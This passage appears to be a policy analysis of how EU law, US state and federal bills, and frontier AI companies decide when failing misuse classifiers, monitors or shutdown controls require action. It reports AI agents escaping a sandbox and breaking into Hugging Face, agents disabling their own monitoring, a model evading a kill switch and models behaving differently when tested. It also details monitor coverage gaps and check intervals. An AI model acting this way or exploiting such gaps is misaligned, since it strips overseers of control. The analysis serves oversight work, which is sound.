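Their criticism also applies to a rising miss rate, which is a pattern across many events. If a detector missed hundreds of people but no one was injured, Article 73 would not require a report. Medical device manufacturers, by contrast, must report certain trends in non-serious incidents.

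### Machines with safety components that learn

The amending law moved most of the AI rules for machinery into the Machinery Regulation (2023), which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. The regulation already covers safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and an independent body must assess them before sale. This description clearly fits a detector that keeps learning in the factory, but it is less clear whether it fits one that the manufacturer trains and then freezes.

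The regulation also requires such systems to record data on their safety decisions and keep it for a year. These records help investigators reconstruct an accident but, like a misuse filter's logs, do not show which demands the detector missed.

AI safety components in machines can still be high-risk under the AI Act, but the Act's chain of duties no longer applies to them directly. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes that regulation as now the primary framework for AI with a safety function in a machine.

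The amending law requires the Commission to carry over the requirements on risk management, accuracy and instructions, and the articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. It leaves out Article 26, which obliges deployers to monitor a system and stop using it if it presents a risk. It also leaves out Article 20 on corrective action, but the Machinery Regulation has a similar duty for manufacturers.

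### A person detector that gets worse

Suppose a company makes presses with a camera that stops the machine when a person enters the danger zone. The company declares a miss rate of 0.1 percent in the instructions. A factory runs 50 of these presses, and people enter each danger zone 20 times a day, 250 days a year. That makes 250,000 entries a year and about 250 misses. A separate light barrier catches 99 percent of the people the camera misses, so two or three entries a year go undetected.

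In autumn 2028 the factory gives its workers darker overalls, and the camera's miss rate rises to 0.5 percent. The camera now has about 1,250 misses a year, and the light barrier fails to catch 12 or 13 of them.

No EU rule specifies how often to test the camera, so whether anyone notices a higher miss rate depends on the manufacturer's monitoring plan. Suppose the plan calls for 2,000 staged entries a month with a dummy, and an investigation after six misses. The tests would trigger an investigation in about 1.7 percent of months at the declared miss rate of 0.1 percent, and in about 93 percent of months if the rate rose to 0.5 percent. But if the dummy still wears the old overalls, the tests will continue to show a miss rate of 0.1 percent.

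The next table assumes that the Commission copies the AI Act's incident deadlines into the Machinery Regulation.

| Event | Who must act | Required response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests show 0.5 percent | Manufacturer | Analyse the result under its monitoring plan | Set by the plan |
| Manufacturer has reason to believe the press does not conform | Manufacturer | Correct, withdraw or recall it | Immediately |
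| Press presents a risk to health or safety | Manufacturer | Also inform the national authorities | Immediately |
| Press seriously injures a worker | Manufacturer | Report a serious incident | 15 days at most |
| Press kills a worker | Manufacturer | Report a serious incident | 10 days at most |
| Authority finds that the press breaches the rules | Manufacturer | Correct, withdraw or recall it | Set by the authority |

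The second row is difficult because the answer depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment. If the assessment accepted no more than 0.2 percent, the press no longer conforms and the manufacturer clearly has a duty to act. If it accepted up to 1 percent, the manufacturer can argue that the remaining risk is still acceptable and that only the figure in the instructions needs correcting. An authority could disagree, but it would need its own evidence of how much risk is acceptable.

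An EU directive on work equipment requires employers to keep machines safe throughout their working life, so a factory that knows about the misses must act on them. However, the AI Act does not oblige it to tell the manufacturer. If the same camera were a high-risk component of a lift, the building's operator would have to stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities as soon as the operator had reason to think the camera presented a risk.

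If the change had happened in autumn 2027, the Machinery Regulation would already have required the manufacturer to correct the press and warn the authorities. But the new requirements on declared accuracy, monitoring and serious incidents might not yet have applied.

### A duty to filter intimate images

The amending law also created a rule for filters on image generators and other AI systems, whether or not they are high-risk. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Even if the provider did not intend this use, a system is illegal if it can foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

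The preamble mentions refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, and tools for detecting abuse. The safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Like the duty to limit errors in message scanning, this standard rises as the technology improves and sets no maximum miss rate.

Providers must also be able to correct misuse that they observe or that others report. A single report can therefore trigger the duty to act, as in China, although the preamble limits that duty to measures that are reasonable for the system.

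Testing such a filter raises the same legal problem that Britain's National Crime Agency pointed out for detectors of abuse images. The Act's preamble treats trying to make a system produce illegal material as legitimate when the purpose is to check compliance, but this depends on whether national law provides a defence.

### Risk tiers for general-purpose models

Developers of large general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have separate duties. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their developers must assess and mitigate serious risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons, and report serious incidents.

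A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do this. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) describes signing the code as creating a presumption of compliance. Under the amending law, such codes do not grant this presumption, but providers can demonstrate compliance by relying on a code that the Commission has found adequate.

Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a provider divides each systemic risk into tiers and explains which ones it would accept. The tiers mainly describe what a model can do, such as how much it could help a beginner make a weapon, and do not cover how often a filter fails. The provider must have safeguards that withstand attempts to get around them, and may go ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, with a safety margin. Otherwise it must add safeguards and reassess the risk, or restrict or withdraw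 the model.

The provider explains its decision in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must describe foreseeable conditions under which the explanation would no longer hold. If the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that the explanation has been seriously undermined, it must update the report within a reasonable time. It must normally update the report for its most capable models at least every six months.

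The Code allows a company to set a trigger value for its weapons classifier in this report, but does not require it. If the report stated that the risk was acceptable only while the miss rate stayed below 3 percent, a rise from 1 to 5 percent would require a new assessment. With only a mention of "effective filtering" in the report, the company would first have to decide whether a 5 percent miss rate seriously undermined its case that the risk was acceptable.

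Martino Lena objects that the Code requires providers to justify their risk tiers but lets them decide what counts as an adequate justification. Some value judgments also look like technical details. For example, when OpenAI tested what its GPT-6 Astra model could do, it counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have helped. This guards against underestimating a dangerous model but sometimes leads to overestimating it. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points where developers make such judgments and require developers to explain each one. This would make companies' thresholds easier to compare, but companies would still set them.

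### What the Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself and request corrective measures. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can request further safeguards. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

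A misuse filter is usually part of the service built around a model. The amending law made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most services whose provider also developed the model, including the leading companies' own chatbots. For these services, the office can send a simple request for information, which the company may decline to answer, or a formal decision, which it must obey. A false answer to either can lead to a fine. The office can also inspect premises and order a company to provide access to its system.

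The AI Office could therefore ask a company for its filter's miss rate, or run its own tests of the filter. No EU rule sets a maximum miss rate, so if the Office thought the rate was too high, it would have to show that the company had breached a more general duty.

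## Misuse classifiers and monitors at frontier AI companies

EU law sets no maximum miss rate for a chatbot's weapons filter, so the company that runs the filter decides how many misses are too many. Frontier companies, which build the most capable models, publish some test results and some promises about when they would stop. OpenAI halted work on its models several times in 2026. In its published reasons, it cited particular incidents and the abilities of one model, but no failure rate set in advance.

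### What can go wrong

An input classifier scores a user's request before the model answers, and an output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it. An exchange classifier scores the request and answer together. If a score is too high, the system blocks the answer.

An activity monitor watches an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a command line. It looks for unauthorised actions, such as leaving a sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent is supposed to work. Monitors often only raise an alert, so someone must also be able to stop the agent in time.

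Misuse classifiers and monitors can miss harmful cases or flag harmless ones. They can also fail because they don't run on some of the traffic, or because someone has switched them off or misconfigured them. Tests of the detector don't reveal these last two kinds of failure. A monitor that catches 99 percent of the harmful actions it sees, but covers only 80 percent of activity, catches about 79 percent of harmful actions overall (0.99 × 0.80). Tests would show a miss rate of 1 percent, but the real rate is about 21 percent. Test records for diesel generators had the same problem when they left out time under maintenance.

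### Anthropic's classifier tests

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which compared four systems that guard Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers working for bounties tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. A language model graded each answer against a checklist, and an answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it produced harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions.

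The ranges in the table are 95 percent confidence intervals, which treat the findings as independent events.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts (range) | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 (0.010 to 0.032) | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 (0.001 to 0.032) | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 (0.003 to 0.021) | 0.036% |
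| Two-stage classifier with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 (0.0001 to 0.028) | 0.050% |

The last system has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability. If that system were exactly as weak as the first, testers would still have found at most one vulnerability about 12 percent of the time. The bounties and the questions also changed between tests.

Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, but this rate doesn't measure how often dangerous requests would get through. Most attempts were steps in a search, and a method that works once will probably work again until the company fixes it. In hardware terms, this is a systematic failure. The time testers needed is more informative. They spent about 1,736 hours on the last system, and the one successful attack took 30 hours to find. Nobody found a method that got the model to answer all eight questions in at least half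 the detail of an unguarded model.

That result also depends on who is testing. Bounty hunters found no such method for the two-stage system without the probe either, but experts outside the programme found one using automated tools and substantial effort.

The closest figure to a miss rate comes from about 7,000 recorded exchanges by testers whose work was not used to train the classifiers. The best probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, let through about 1.4 percent of attacks when set to refuse 0.1 percent of ordinary conversations. Cunningham and colleagues note that their scoring may understate how often attacks succeed. The attacks were also fixed in advance, whereas real attackers can adapt to each refusal.

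To measure false alarms, the researchers ran the final system in the background on a month of real Claude traffic, where it flagged 0.05 percent of queries. Some of those queries may have been dangerous, so this is an upper limit on the share of traffic wrongly refused. On a service with 10 million queries a day, that rate would mean up to 5,000 wrongful refusals daily. The paper compares the rate with 0.38 percent for an earlier system. In the paper's own comparison of designs, however, the older design refused only 0.073 percent, and two of the newer designs refused less than the final one.

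An average refusal rate over all traffic can also hide a much higher rate for a few users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the earlier system, reports that the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of chemistry questions from one standard exam set and 26 percent from a harder one. A professional chemist could therefore have had far more questions refused than the overall rate suggested.

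The final system screens all traffic with the probe and sends about 5.5 percent to a separate classifier, whose output is combined with the probe's to reach a decision. The probe and classifier make less similar mistakes than two ordinary classifiers do, so using both catches more attacks. Two shutdown valves in a plant similarly give more protection when they do not fail from a common cause. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1 percent to computation, which removes one reason for leaving traffic unscreened.

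### OpenAI's activity monitors

OpenAI has published much less about error rates. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that worked alone for long periods and took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI built a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can pause it for the user to decide whether to continue. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. It gave no counts, and even exact counts would have been hard to compare because the model did not always repeat its earlier actions in the replay.

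In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's monitors for such behaviour were not running in those tests, so their miss rate did not affect the outcome. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, namely internal use of its frontier models and their training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful actions.

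In the expanded system, probes first screen a model's internal activity, and OpenAI accepts more false alarms from them so that they miss less. An AI reviewer reads what the probes flag, and investigating agents examine what the reviewer flags. OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5 percent of the activity that the probes don't flag, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

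This sample addresses the denominator problem because it covers traffic the probes did not flag. But it is small for rare events. If the probes miss *n* harmful episodes, the chance that the sample contains none of them is 0.95ⁿ. That chance stays above 5 percent until *n* reaches 59, so a clean sample cannot rule out several dozen misses. If the AI reviewer detected only 80 percent of the harmful episodes in the sample, *n* would have to reach 74.

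OpenAI has reported the monitor's speed in two cases. In OpenAI's own replay of the July incident, the monitor raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that no independent check of this replay has appeared. In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

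The September case is better evidence because it was real. But one detection in one known breach is statistically compatible with a catch rate as low as 5 percent, and the record would not include any breach that nobody noticed.

Speed also depends on when the checks happen. In the most advanced training runs, the reviewer looks at an agent's work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier steps. An agent could therefore work for hours in a single turn before the next check. OpenAI is moving towards a maximum of 30 minutes between checks.

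Monitors can also have gaps that their operator does not know about. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, spent three weeks examining OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood in July and found flaws that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had weakened monitoring during routine coding work.

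### Turning testers' effort into a risk threshold

None of these figures shows how much harm a given miss rate would cause. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) proposes a way to link miss rates to harm and to require action based on the result. Researchers from Redwood Research, the UK AI Security Institute and other groups wrote the paper.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that a developer can argue that its model lacks the ability to help with a dangerous project, or that safeguards stop it from helping. Clymer and colleagues assume the model could help, so their argument rests on the safeguards.

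The developer first sets a threshold, *T*, for the extra harm it would accept, such as a number of expected deaths a year. Experts write a set of requests that an attacker might make. Testers try to get the model to answer these requests, and the developer records how long each tester spends getting past the safeguards. It measures account bans separately and adds the time an attacker would lose to them.

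The next step converts time into risk. Suppose attackers make *a* attempts a year and each success causes harm *D*. If *f*(*t*) describes how much time they are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, the yearly risk is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Safeguards change *p*(*t*). An attacker who makes *r* requests at a rate of *Q* a day needs *r*/*Q* days with an unguarded model. With safeguards, the same progress takes an extra *E*(*r*) days, the time needed to get past them:

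*p*_guarded(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unguarded(*r*/*Q*)

The model's contribution is the risk with the guarded model minus the risk if nobody had the model at all.

A hypothetical example shows how this produces a trigger value. Suppose there are 50 attempts a year, each lasting 100 days, and each success kills 1,000 people. Without AI, an attempt succeeds 0.1 percent of the time, which gives 50 expected deaths a year. With an unguarded model, the chance of success is 0.2 percent after 50 days, 0.3 percent after 60 and 1 percent after 100. Attackers make two requests a day when nothing blocks them.

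If the safeguards add half a day to each request, an attacker completes 100 requests in 100 days and makes as much progress as a user without safeguards would in 50 days. Expected deaths are 50 × 0.002 × 1,000 = 100, so the model adds 50. If the delay falls to a third of a day, the attacker completes 120 requests, the chance of success rises to 0.3 percent, and the model adds 100 deaths. A developer with *T* at 100 would have to act before the delay fell that far. With no working safeguards, the model would add 450 deaths.

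Real results would be less even, because a tester may search for weeks and then reuse one method for every request. The developer therefore needs the whole curve *E*(*r*), not just an average.

Clymer and colleagues pair the risk estimate with three policies. The developer does not release a model if its estimated risk is above *T*. After release, testers keep looking for weaknesses, including any that circulate online. If the estimate is on course to exceed *T*, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

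The month has to be shorter than the time an attacker needs. To check this, the researchers simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. With their example values, the risk took three months to pass *T*, because attackers who had just gained full access still needed months of work. The researchers call the one-month figure arbitrary, and a threat that takes only days would need a much faster response.

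This proposal comes closer to a working trigger than any other AI proposal or rule so far. It has a number, continuing measurement, a responsible party, a response and a deadline. It also ties the number to harm, as the FAA did when it linked engine shutdown rates to diversion times. However, the developer in the paper is hypothetical, and the paper does not give a value for *T*.

### Where the estimate is weakest

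The risk estimate is proportional to *a* and *D*, which experts have to guess. If there were 100 attempts a year in the example instead of 50, the model would already add 100 deaths with the same safeguards. Engineers can correct a valve's assumed failure rate after a few years of service, but nobody can correct these guesses that way because the attacks are so rare that there may never have been one.

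The model also makes six simplifying assumptions, some of which Clymer and colleagues acknowledge are false:

- attackers succeed only after at least two weeks of work;
- a fixed number of attempts occur each year, spread evenly;
- attempts are independent of each other;
- AI affects the risk only by saving time;
- attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unguarded model;
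- they make a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from more.

The researchers argue that a developer can make each assumption cautious enough to overstate the risk. But the simulation's fixed number of attempts looks hard to defend as cautious, because a published method for getting past the safeguards could attract people who would not otherwise have tried. With more attempts, the risk would pass *T* in less than three months.

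Much of the evidence in the example is expert assessment, including the evidence that the requests are typical and the estimates cautious. Clymer and colleagues call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, though they consider it generally better than no model. They also warn that too much caution at every step would lead to "crying wolf". The method suits slow projects that need many requests, but it works poorly where a few answers are enough to cause harm or where the routes to harm are too numerous for any set of test requests to cover.

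### What companies promised in advance

The published promises set thresholds for a model's capability rather than for a safeguard's failure rate. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines capability levels by what a model could do if someone misused it. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. An internal advisory group recommends the safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

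Other companies have made similar promises. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies it compared set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards are insufficient for the risks. A capability threshold determines when a company needs strong safeguards, but not when those safeguards have become too weak. The EU's Code of Practice would let a company state a failure rate at which its safeguards are too weak, but doesn't require one.

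The promises also cover some models better than others. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote with California's law and the EU AI Act in mind, applies to released models, but to internal models only in some cases. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI used only internally.

### The pauses of 2026

| When (2026) | What OpenAI stopped | What prompted it |
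|---|---|---|
| Before 20 July | Internal access to a model built for long tasks | Unwanted actions that earlier tests had not revealed |
| July | Runs in research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face incident |
| Announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks | The Hugging Face incident and evidence about Astra's abilities |
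| From 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days | A model in training that reached the internet |

The August pause came closest to following a threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites preliminary evidence that the company's coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework had committed the company to pausing development at that level. The framework's wording is weaker. It calls for sufficient safeguards during development and lets the company judge whether a pause is necessary.

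OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although OpenAI's announcement listed that incident first among the reasons for urgency. On either account, the pause followed a dangerous ability or a breach. OpenAI did not claim that its monitors had exceeded an error limit. It could not have claimed this for the tests in which the July incident began, because the monitors were not running.

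Acting on a single event can be sensible, as airlines do when they investigate every engine shutdown. A sandbox escape proves that a way out exists, and other agents can use it until somebody closes it, so waiting for a fourth escape in 25 runs would make no sense.

The weakness of this approach is that a slow rise in a classifier's miss rate may never produce an incident that anyone notices.

### A 30-minute rule

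In August, OpenAI also described a rule for single alerts. If the monitor detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

This is a strict trigger, because one alert is enough and the activity stops if the teams remain unsure. OpenAI has since built a control that can stop a model from producing further output in research work within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The burden on the teams depends on the false-alarm rate. If OpenAI monitored 100,000 runs a day and wrongly raised a top-priority alert on one in 10,000, the teams would have to clear ten false alerts a day, each within half an hour.

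But the rule is triggered only by what the monitor detects. If the monitor gets worse, it raises fewer alerts and OpenAI pauses less often, so a month with few alerts could mean either that the agents behaved well or that the monitor is failing.

On 29 September, OpenAI published initial guidelines for the reinforcement learning stage of training. They cover alignment training (teaching a model to act as intended), containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The company recommends live monitoring with high recall, meaning a low miss rate, and a system that automatically pauses a training run before it causes harm. It also recommends "blocking thresholds" for how often a model recognises that it is being tested, since a model may behave better than usual when it knows this. The article gives no values for the thresholds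 or the recall.

OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines do not cover a model's use after training.

By November, OpenAI had gone further. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it says that it has introduced safety cases, requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, and considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. It also monitors all internal deployments that use tools. At each stage, OpenAI assesses whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access. That standard allows many kinds of evidence, but outsiders cannot tell from it what miss rate would stop a model from advancing.

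OpenAI could build a failure-rate trigger from the 5 percent sample it already takes. For example, it could be required to investigate whenever a month's sample contained four or more harmful episodes that the probes had missed. If the probes normally miss 20 a month, the sample would contain one on average. Assuming the reviewer recognised every harmful episode it saw, chance alone would trigger an investigation in about 2 percent of months. If the misses rose to 100 a month, the rule would trigger an investigation in about 74 percent of months. The rule would not cover the most advanced training runs or OpenAI's internal coding agents, because their activity skips the probes and goes straight to the AI reviewer. OpenAI would need a separate sample of the activity that the reviewer had passed to cover those.

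## American and British rules for frontier AI

California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for the most powerful AI models. All three laws cover companies based on their size and mostly define reportable incidents by the harm involved. None sets a miss rate at which a company must repair a filter or monitor, so companies still choose that rate themselves or have none.

### California's SB 53

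The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, from a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or from the model evading control.

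A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this leads to death or injury;
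- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The fourth kind of reportable event under SB 53 does not require a death, injury or catastrophe, although CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the reporting duty as limited to these. This fourth kind is the closest the law comes to a trigger based on a failed safeguard, but it sets no failure rate and applies only if the model used deception outside a test designed to provoke it. A company does not have to report that a weapons classifier's miss rate rose from 1 to 5 percent because users found new wordings that evade it, or that an engineer forgot to switch a monitor on.

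The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how narrow the definition is. Nobody died, and no reported damage came near $1 billion. OpenAI would have had to report it only if its agents had used deception to get past its controls in a way that showed a higher catastrophic risk.

Large developers must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's capability thresholds and how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. A company that promised to restrict its service once its filter missed 3 percent of dangerous requests would be legally required to do so. But the law does not require any such figure, and a company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Companies therefore take on less legal risk if they keep their frameworks vague.

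*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the law, requires the state to produce an annual summary of reported incidents starting in 2027. Developers do not have to report how many dangerous requests their safeguards handled, so nobody will be able to calculate a failure rate from the number of incidents. A separate annual review will cover whether the definitions of covered models and companies are out of date, but it does not have to cover the harm figures or the list of incidents.

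### New York, Illinois and the new auditors

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same template. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law's definitions and thresholds are close to those of the other two laws. Both newer laws shorten the usual reporting deadline to 72 hours. According to the Illinois Senate Democrats, developers in Illinois report to the emergency management agency and the attorney general, and have 24 hours to do so if lives are in imminent danger.

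Illinois also requires frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year to undergo annual audits by an independent third party. Latham & Watkins (2026) found no equivalent requirement in California or New York law. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The governor signed the law in July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

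The auditor checks the company's compliance with the law, which largely leaves the standard for a filter to the company's own framework. If the company promises only "effective filtering", a filter that misses 5 percent of dangerous requests could pass. Audits are also annual, so if the filter gets worse a month after one audit, the auditor would not detect the decline until the next, 11 months later.

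In September 2026, California passed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Governor Gavin Newsom then ordered state agencies to speed up both, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). Under these laws, auditors could eventually measure miss rates independently of developers, but the laws do not specify what a developer must do after a bad result.

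| Law | Who is covered | What triggers the duty | Required response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incident | Report to the state | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incident | Report to the state | 72 hours |
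| SB 315 (Illinois) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | Report to the state | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Those with revenue above $500 million | Each year | Independent audit, published with redactions | From 2028 |
| SB 813 (California) | Organisations that verify AI safety | The governor's order | State publishes criteria for applicants | 1 May 2027 |
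| AB 1405 (California) | AI auditors | The governor's order | State completes key work on the register | 1 December 2027 |

### California's November recommendations

Newsom's order also asked for advice on stricter rules. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, and Newsom presented it two days later. It mainly proposes that the state, instead of the companies, set baseline safety standards, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Licensed auditors would turn these standards into test procedures, apply them throughout a model's development and use, and give regulators their unredacted findings.

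A miss-rate limit would fit well into such a system. The state could set the maximum, the auditor could measure the rate, and the regulator would see the result even if the company preferred not to publish it. However, the published accounts of the recommendations do not mention a maximum.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists other proposals, including a 48-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents and limits on using AI to design AI. The state might also assign auditors to companies. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. An auditor deciding whether a seventh miss should count would feel that pressure too.

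State officials could also order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, though the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and to investigate after each order. A failing monitor could be part of their evidence, but no particular failure rate would oblige them to act.

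The shutdown mechanism is a safety component, and an order to stop is a demand on it. Like a diesel generator, it may sit idle for months and then fail when someone needs it. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* mentions an OpenAI agent that did not respond to a kill switch and bypassed several other safeguards before someone stopped it manually. The California report recommends that developers demonstrate that they can shut down their models, but one successful demonstration is weak evidence of reliability. To show 95 percent reliability with 95 percent confidence, a developer would need 59 trials without a failure, as with the NRC's emergency power sources, and the trials would have to include agents that resist shutdown.

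The recommendations are not binding. Legislators could introduce bills based on them from 7 December.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft law. Under the draft, the government could block only models that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

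According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the policy framework behind the draft bill would cover developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, outside evaluators would assess each company periodically. If they found an imminent risk, they would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to report it to the Department of Commerce, so a three-month assessment could delay the warning by three months. Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

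Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents disclosed by leading AI companies has caused harm on this scale. That does not prove the threshold is too high, because the threshold concerns future risk, and a minor incident can reveal a serious risk. But the evaluator would have to show that a catastrophe was both foreseeable and imminent. A weapons classifier that began missing five times as many requests would be worrying, but it might not meet that test unless someone was known to be exploiting the failure.

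Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill in the House of Representatives.

### Shutdown and audit bills in Congress

Congressmen Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. It would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order developers to take any of these steps after consulting other officials.

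The bill again covers only large systems. Training compute must have cost more than $100 million, and the operator must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Read literally, the revenue requirement could exempt a new system in its first year, because it earned nothing the year before. Operators would have 15 days to report a covered incident. Penalties could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order.

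Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill probably would not have covered that incident. The break-in began in a test of an unreleased model, and the bill excludes both systems that a company does not offer to others and incidents during structured testing.

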